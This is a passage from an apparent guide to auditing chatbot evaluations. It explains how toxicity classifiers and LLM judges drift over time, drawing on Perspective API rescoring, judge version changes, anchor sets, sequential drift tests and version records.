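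The strongest evidence comes from a controlled training run, in which the auditor trains two copies of the starting model with the same prompts and settings, one using the suspect reward model and the other a corrected version. The auditor should repeat each run with at least three random seeds, as Ferrara and colleagues did, to show how much results vary by chance. The auditor should also test copies saved at intervals during training, because some of the damage that Yuan and colleagues saw from general rewards grew as training went on. If only the copy trained with the suspect reward model moves away from the starting model's behaviour, that reward model is the cause.

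A bias in the labels does not always visibly affect a chatbot's answers. The 227 annotators favoured answers with formatting, such as headings and bullet points, about as strongly as they favoured long ones. Ordinary DPO made the small model's answers a third longer, but the share with formatting rose by only 3.5 percentage points, which was within the margin of error. The learned reward still reflected the preference, since it predicted annotators' votes better when the two answers differed in formatting. An auditor who finds a gap in the reward but no change in the chatbot should report both, because the next developer may use the same reward model with a weaker penalty.

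## Detecting when the classifier has changed

An audit's results hold only for the scorer, texts and human labels that the auditor used, and any of these can become outdated within months. Classifier drift is a change over time in how a scorer's output relates to human judgment. If nobody notices it, a chatbot can appear to become more or less biased even though its answers have not changed.

### What may have changed

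Suppose a classifier flagged 20% of a chatbot's answers as hostile to tradition in January but only 12% in June. The chatbot may be giving fewer hostile answers, or the classifier may have changed because its developer retrained it, replaced the model behind it or edited its prompt. An unchanged classifier may also flag fewer answers if users have started asking about other topics, because it may miss hostile answers of a kind that was rare in January.

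A change in human norms is harder to notice because it does not affect the scores. If readers come to see a phrase as an insult, the classifier will still pass it. It will flag the same share of answers even as readers object to a larger share.

To tell these causes apart, the auditor keeps the January answers. In June, the scorer scores them again and people label them again.

| What changed | June scores for the January answers | June human labels for the January answers | Agreement between scorer and people on the June answers |
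|---|---|---|---|
| The scorer | Different | Same | Higher or lower |
| The texts | Same | Same | Higher or lower |
| Human norms | Same | Different | Usually lower |

A result counts as "different" only if the change is larger than ordinary variation. An LLM judge may score the same answer differently twice in one day, and annotators can be inconsistent too. To measure this variation, the auditor should have part of the January set scored and labelled twice at the start. If nothing in the table has changed and people also flag fewer of the June answers, the chatbot has probably improved.

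### Perspective API

Jigsaw launched Perspective API in 2017 to help websites moderate comments, and at its peak it processed 500 million requests a day. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that will probably make someone leave a discussion.

*The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) describes how Jigsaw produced the labels for its toxicity model. At least ten crowdworkers, whose backgrounds Jigsaw did not document, rated each comment on a four-point scale without seeing the rest of the conversation. Jigsaw then merged their ratings into one label. The model's score estimates how likely a reader is to find a comment toxic, not how severe the toxicity is.

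Hartmann and colleagues point out that the definition of toxicity requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, while the instructions let annotators label a comment toxic if either was true. A rude joke that is unlikely to drive anyone away would be toxic under the instructions but not under the definition.

Jigsaw's Lucy Vasserman told Tech Brew in 2023 that the team had built the tool for conversations between people, but that researchers and developers were now using it on generative models. Error rates measured on readers' comments may not hold for chatbot answers, even if the scorer is the same.

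Jigsaw also retrained the model regularly, and had good reasons to. Early versions scored "I am a gay man" as toxic, and people keep inventing new slurs. But users could not stay on an old version. Jigsaw announced some updates in an online group and warned that it could not announce all of them.

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured how changes to the Perspective toxicity classifier affected scores on RealToxicityPrompts. Researchers use this collection of about 100,000 sentence openings to test whether a language model will continue a sentence in a toxic way. The collection came with Perspective scores from 2020 or earlier, and Pozzobon and colleagues scored the same openings again in February 2023.

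Rescoring cut the number of openings above 0.5, the cut-off for "toxic", from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper calls this a 49% reduction, although these counts give 46%. About 10,000 openings went from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 went the other way. The collection was built with 25,000 full sentences from each quarter of the scale. After rescoring, the top quarter contained about 5,000 and the bottom quarter about 49,000.

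The texts were identical, so the scorer must have changed. The rescoring cannot show which version was closer to human judgment, because that would take new human labels.

The change also affected the ranking of language models in HELM, a well-known benchmark from Stanford University. HELM had tested 37 models on these openings and scored each model's continuations only once, when the model joined. Models that joined in different months could therefore have scores from different versions of Perspective. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the continuations in April 2023, the share rated toxic changed for 13 models, which changed the ranks of 24.

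HELM had been running for only about six months when OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd in its toxicity ranking, where first place is the least toxic. The model's share of toxic continuations fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%, but many models had nearly equal scores, so a small change could move one past several others. The least toxic models hardly moved.

Research on reducing toxicity had the same problem. The paper introducing one method, UDDIA, compared new scores for UDDIA's outputs with older scores for its competitors, copied from an earlier paper. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the outputs together, UDDIA's average worst-case toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%, but it compared less favorably with its competitors than it had at publication.

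Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that a benchmark keep a control set of texts and rescore it whenever a new model is added. If the control scores have changed, the maintainers should rescore every earlier model too. Authors should publish their models' outputs and the date of scoring, so that others can rescore them.

### Filtering and grading with the same tool

Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective API. In 29 of them, researchers used it to filter training data for language models, and in 61 they used it to evaluate language models. If the same tool filters a model's training data and evaluates the model, the evaluation is circular.

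Suppose a classifier used to filter training data wrongly removes 40% of the harmless texts in a dialect but only 10% of other texts (these numbers are invented). If the dialect was 5% of the original data, it is 3.4% of what is left. A model trained on this data will probably write the dialect less often and understand it less well. If the same classifier then grades the model, it will find less to flag, partly because the model uses less of the dialect, and the developer will read the low toxicity score as a success.

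Researchers also used Perspective scores as training labels for other classifiers and then evaluated those classifiers with Perspective. A classifier that reproduced Perspective's errors would score higher than one that avoided them.

A drift check compares a classifier with an earlier version of itself, so it misses errors that were there from the beginning. The auditor needs human labels to find those. A developer who filters data with one classifier should grade the resulting model with another trained on different labels.

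### The closure of Perspective API

Jigsaw will close Perspective API on 31 December 2026 and offers no direct help with moving to another tool, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that date, nobody will be able to rescore old texts with Perspective or add a new chatbot to a ranking based on its scores.

Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Anyone who builds a successor to Perspective can score the same texts and see where the two tools differ. Their archive contains only scores and record numbers, so users must get the texts from the original datasets, some of which are no longer complete. The scores are also a snapshot, so they don't show how earlier versions of Perspective would have scored the texts. Hartmann and colleagues recommend using the archive only for historical comparisons.

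They also list ten requirements for a replacement. The five technical ones are a citable version for every result, a stated construct with stated limits, input that includes the context of a comment, scores that reflect how far people agree, and separate validation in each language. The other five concern governance:

- independence from vendors and from the systems under evaluation
- open model weights, data and annotation guidelines
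- a definition of toxicity written with the communities it affects
- continuous outside audits, with published corrections
- funding from several institutions, so that no single one can end the service

No current classifier meets both of the first two technical requirements. Detoxify, an open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and so uses Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. OpenAI offers its moderation tool under a name ending in "latest" and may change the model behind that name. Open models such as Llama Guard let users write their own definition in a prompt, but users rarely keep careful records of prompt versions.

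Perspective may have been no worse than its competitors. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that its faults are unusually visible because Jigsaw published so much about it, including its own tests for bias.

### When a new judge replaces an old one

Developers often replace an LLM judge when a newer model comes out, but the new judge may not be more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that moving from a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to one with 4 billion raised accuracy from 46% to 62% on one test set. But none of nine comparisons between successive releases of another model, MiniMax, showed a reliable difference.

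Two judges with the same accuracy can still give different scores. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three judges score the same machine-learning research proposals with the same prompt. They describe a judge's score roughly as

$$\text{score} = g(w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + \dots + b)$$

Each z is the judge's assessment of one quality, such as soundness or evidence, and each w is the weight the judge gives that quality. The constant b makes the judge stricter or more lenient overall, and g converts the total into a grade. A new version of the judge can differ in any of these. The made-up scores below illustrate the effects on four answers.

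| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | |
| New judge, moved origin (b) | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 | Convert the scores |
| New judge, changed order (w) | 5 | 3 | 8 | 6 | Rescore all the old answers, or keep the old judge |
| New judge, lost resolution (g) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | Do not use the new judge |

If the origin has moved so that every score is one point higher, subtracting one point recovers the old scores. If the order of the answers has changed, no such conversion works, because two answers with the same old score can get different new ones. If the classifier has lost resolution, the new scores contain almost no information about which answer is better.

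The next table gives the actual results as the average change in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the scores usually spread. The 48 anchors were proposals chosen for the check, including some known to be sound and some known to be flawed.

| Replacement | Change on the 48 anchors | Change on the other proposals | Share of the top 30% that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 37% |
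| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 59% |

Newer judges are therefore not always stricter, as people often assume. The average is also a poor description of two of the three changes.

The new Mistral judge gave the same score to 93% of the proposals outside the anchor set. It still wrote a specific explanation for each proposal, and the defects it listed distinguished sound proposals from flawed ones, so someone who read only the explanations would have noticed nothing wrong. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored part of the spread in scores, and the same judge distinguished normally between pieces of computer code. An auditor therefore has to test the combination of model, prompt and task that the evaluation will use.

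The new Gemma judge was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than the old one on weak proposals and 0.43 more lenient on strong ones. These differences partly cancelled out in the average. A political grader could likewise become stricter on one side's arguments and more lenient on the other's, so an auditor should calculate the change separately for each side and topic.

Qwen's change came closest to a uniform shift in scores. A conversion formula fitted to the scores corrected the average but removed less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores had changed. Converting the scores may therefore be good enough for reporting an average, but it would not restore the old choice of the best proposals. About 25 of the 37 percentage points of turnover in Qwen's top 30% were ordinary inconsistency, which would have occurred even if one version had scored the proposals twice.

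Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls to the judges before a replacement. For scale, having both versions score 48 anchors twice takes 192 calls. The auditor then asks three questions in order:

1. Has the new judge lost resolution? If more than half of its scores have the same value, or if it barely separates the sound anchors from the flawed ones, do not use it.
2. Has the order changed? If the two versions' rankings differ more than each version's own rankings do when it scores the anchors twice, rescore everything or keep the old judge.
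3. Has only the origin moved? If more than 10% of the anchors fall on different sides of the cut-off under the two versions, convert the scores.

Zhang and Yang set these thresholds after seeing much of their data, then tested them on two further replacements. In one, GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, and the audit result called for converting its scores. The audit detected the problem but understated its size, since 12.5% of the anchors had crossed the cut-off, compared with 33% of the larger set of proposals. Conversion reduced the 33% to 19%. The other replacement, between two DeepSeek models, was not checked on a larger set.

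On the larger set, all three original replacements, including Qwen, reordered the proposals more than the second question allows. An auditor who asked the questions in order would have rejected the new Mistral judge at the first one. For Qwen and Gemma, the auditor would have had to rescore everything or keep the old judge. The study measured the quality of research proposals, so its figures may not hold for values or political stance.

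### Anchor sets

The version audit works when the auditor knows a replacement is coming. If a company changes the classifier without notice, the auditor has only the scores as evidence. An anchor set, a fixed set of texts with fixed human labels, can show whether the classifier has changed.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, applies this idea to a company that monitors its own chatbot. A cheap judge scores every answer, a stronger judge scores a sample, and an alarm goes off if quality seems to fall. The alarm could mean that the chatbot has become worse or that the stronger judge has become harsher. Li's method distinguishes between these as follows:

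1. Before monitoring starts, set aside 200 answers with human labels. These are the anchors.
2. Have the stronger judge score all the anchors. Record the average gap between its scores and the human labels as the baseline.
3. After every five new answers from the chatbot, pick an anchor at random and have the current judge score it again.
4. Compare the new gap with the baseline, and update a running total of evidence that the judge has changed.
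5. If this total crosses its threshold before the quality alarm, or within 300 answers after it, attribute the alarm to the judge. Otherwise, attribute it to the chatbot.

The chatbot cannot affect the anchors, so a lasting change in their scores must come from the judge. A changed judge can also set off the quality alarm, so when the anchor scores shift and the alarm goes off, the developer using this method attributes both to the judge. The chatbot may have become worse at the same time, but the developer cannot tell until the judge has a new baseline.

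The 300-answer wait is there because the quality alarm may go off first. The stronger judge scores new answers more often than it scores anchors, so evidence can build up faster in the main stream.

### Why repeated tests give false alarms

Each significance test can produce a false alarm, so the risk grows when auditors compare many groups or rerun an ordinary test after every new anchor.

Li simulated streams of 1,200 answers, with one anchor after every five, and ran an ordinary test each time a new anchor score arrived. When nothing had changed, these tests gave a false alarm in 75% of streams, and in 67% on a second dataset. Li's method gave false alarms in 3%.

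That method treats the evidence like a series of bets. The running total starts at 1, and each anchor score changes it:

$$\text{new total} = \text{old total} \times \big(1 + \text{stake} \times (\text{baseline} - \text{new gap})\big)$$

This total tracks a bet that the judge has become harsher, and another tracks a bet that it has become more lenient. Gaps run from 0 to 1, and 0.5 means that the judge and the human label agree. With a baseline of 0.50 and a stake of 1, a gap of 0.45 increases the total by 5%, and if the next gap is 0.55, the total shrinks by 5%. The stake can change, but it depends only on earlier anchors.

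If the judge has not changed, no choice of stakes can increase the total on average. Ville's inequality then guarantees that the total has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however often it is checked. Li's first dataset had five quality scores, each with two totals, so the chance that any of the ten ever reaches 100 by luck is at most 10%. At a steady gain of 5% per anchor score, a total would take 95 scores to reach 100.

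Most evaluators do not need this method. An evaluator who publishes results twice a year can rescore the whole anchor set each time and run one ordinary test, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of planned checks.

### How well the method worked

Li tested two real changes of judge in simulated streams of human-rated chatbot answers and summaries. In the first, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro, which raised most scores by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method detected the change in all 60 streams of chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 streams of summaries. Detection typically took about 500 items, or 100 anchor scores. With 50 anchors and one check every 20 items, the method detected the change in 4 of 60 streams.

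The second change tested attribution more directly. Li told the original judge to choose the lower score when in doubt, which made the chatbot look worse. The method correctly attributed the drop to the judge in 110 of 120 streams of chatbot answers and in all 120 streams of summaries, where the scores had fallen further.

With too few anchors, the method can attribute a change in the judge to the chatbot, which can be worse than missing the change. This happened in 98 of 120 streams in a test with an artificially harsher judge, 50 anchors and a shorter wait. The quality alarm had gone off long before the anchors could reveal that the judge had changed.

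### Drift with an unchanged judge

Anchors cannot reveal drift that comes only from new texts. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of drift using German and English customer-service conversations that people had rated for bias, toxicity and personalisation. They fed 500 turns of conversation to an LLM judge and abruptly changed the mix of human ratings after turn 214. At scheduled points, a program revised the judge's prompt to bring its scores closer to the human ratings of the turns so far.

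The table shows one version of the system, with GPT-5.4 nano as the judge, in one type of stream. The error is the average distance from the human rating on a five-point scale.

| Period | Error with the revised prompt | Compared with the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the change | 0.37 | 58% lower |
| Just after the change | 0.66 | 12% higher |
| After the last revision | 0.52 | 25% lower |

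All 12 versions of the system lost some of their advantage right after the change, probably because the revisions had fitted the prompt too closely to the earlier conversations. All were ahead of the original prompt again by the end.

The percentages also imply that the original prompt's error fell from roughly 0.9 to 0.6 when the mix of conversations changed, even though the prompt and the model stayed the same. An evaluator who saw only these errors might think someone had improved the judge. To detect this kind of drift, the auditor needs new human labels for a random sample of recent texts, in addition to the old anchors.

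Revising the prompt whenever recent errors grew too large worked better than revising it on a fixed schedule in most of the settings tested. But the system received a human rating immediately after every turn, which few companies could arrange. Each revision also creates a new scorer, so a company that revises its judge's prompt every week has to rescore its anchors every week before comparing the new results with the previous week's.

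### What an anchor set can miss

Li's method can detect a change in the judge's average score no matter who labelled the anchors. The labels are fixed, so the average gap between the judge's scores and the labels moves by the same amount as the average score. But whether the change is an improvement depends on whose labels the auditor uses. Suppose group A's labels average 0.4 and group B's average 0.6, and the judge's average moves from 0.5 to 0.4. The gap closes if the auditor uses A's labels, but doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 if the auditor uses B's.

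An auditor who tracks agreement instead of averages can miss a change entirely. In this made-up example, the two groups' majority labels match on 80 of 100 anchors.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 80 anchors where the groups agree | 74 | 68 |
| Matches A on the 20 where they differ | 10 | 16 |
| Matches B on the 20 where they differ | 10 | 4 |
| Total agreement with A | 84% | 84% |
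| Total agreement with B | 84% | 72% |

An auditor with only A's labels would report no change, although the new version matches B much less often.

Changes can also cancel out across topics. Li combines all topics to detect general changes sooner but acknowledges that this makes a change confined to one topic harder to detect.

Old labels cause a different problem. Suppose people from one group label the same anchors in 2024 and again in 2026, and an auditor compares both sets of labels with two versions of a scorer:

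| | Agreement with 2024 labels | Agreement with 2026 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 version | 85% | 75% |
| 2026 version | 76% | 84% |

Compared with the 2024 labels alone, the new version seems worse. The 2026 labels show that people's judgments have changed and that the new version has changed in the same direction. Some of the fall in Perspective's scores between 2020 and 2023 could have a similar explanation, but the rescoring alone cannot show how much.

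### Building anchors for several groups

The choice of groups should follow the label under audit. For toxicity, *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* found that the odds of rating a comment as toxic were 1.64 times higher for people who identified as LGBTQ+. They were lower for people who regularly saw others being targeted online, perhaps because those people had become used to it. Experience can therefore matter as well as identity, and an auditor could build and maintain the anchors like this:

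1. Choose about 200 real outputs covering every topic, language and chatbot in the evaluation. Include clear cases, texts near the cut-off and some mirrored political texts.
2. Have several members of each group label every anchor, and keep the labels separate. The sample sizes for a subgroup study apply here too.
3. Have a second panel from each group label a random part of the set in the same month. This shows how much two panels differ when norms have not had time to change.
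4. Rescore the whole set before each publication and after any known change to the scorer. Report the results by group and by topic.
5. Each time, add a random sample of recent outputs with new labels from the same groups.

Because both versions score the same anchors, the auditor can count the labels that changed. Suppose a new version changes its label on 20 anchors. If 15 of these move away from group B's majority label and 5 move towards it, an imbalance at least that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. If the split is 11 to 9, there is no good evidence that the classifier has moved away from group B's majority labels.

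The anchors should stay private, because a developer who trains a scorer on them will raise its agreement on those texts without necessarily improving it on others.

A reasonable schedule is to relabel a random quarter of the anchors every year. The anchors on a topic need relabelling sooner if the annotation guide changes, if an event gives a word a new meaning, or if people start to disagree with the scorer on recent texts about that topic.

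The second panel from the first month provides the baseline. If two panels from a group originally gave the same majority label to 85% of the anchors and a new panel matches the old labels on 84%, the old labels are still usable. If the match has fallen to 70%, either the group's norms have changed or the auditor has recruited a different kind of person. Asking some of the original annotators to relabel the texts helps to tell which. The auditor should keep the old labels alongside the new ones, since comparing 2024 with 2026 requires both.

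### Version records

None of these checks works if nobody knows which scorer produced a result. For every scoring run, the evaluator should record:

- the exact model version, the full prompt and the settings
- the cut-off and the date
- the versions of the annotation guide and the anchor labels
- the anchor results for each group

A name such as "latest" does not identify a version. For a model with public weights, the evaluator can record a hash, a short code computed from the model file that changes if the file does. Hartmann and colleagues cite EleutherAI's widely used evaluation software as an example of version tracking. Each test has a version number, and contributors who make a change that affects the results raise that number and record the date and a description of the change.

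A dated version on a company's servers is less secure than a saved copy of the weights, because the company can withdraw it. The evaluator should therefore also keep the scored texts and their individual scores. If the classifier has to be replaced, the evaluator can then run the old and new ones on the same texts while both are available. People who still rely on Perspective API have until 31 December to do this. If Perspective flags 20% of their stored texts and its replacement flags 15%, a fall of five percentage points in next year's results could come entirely from the change of tool.
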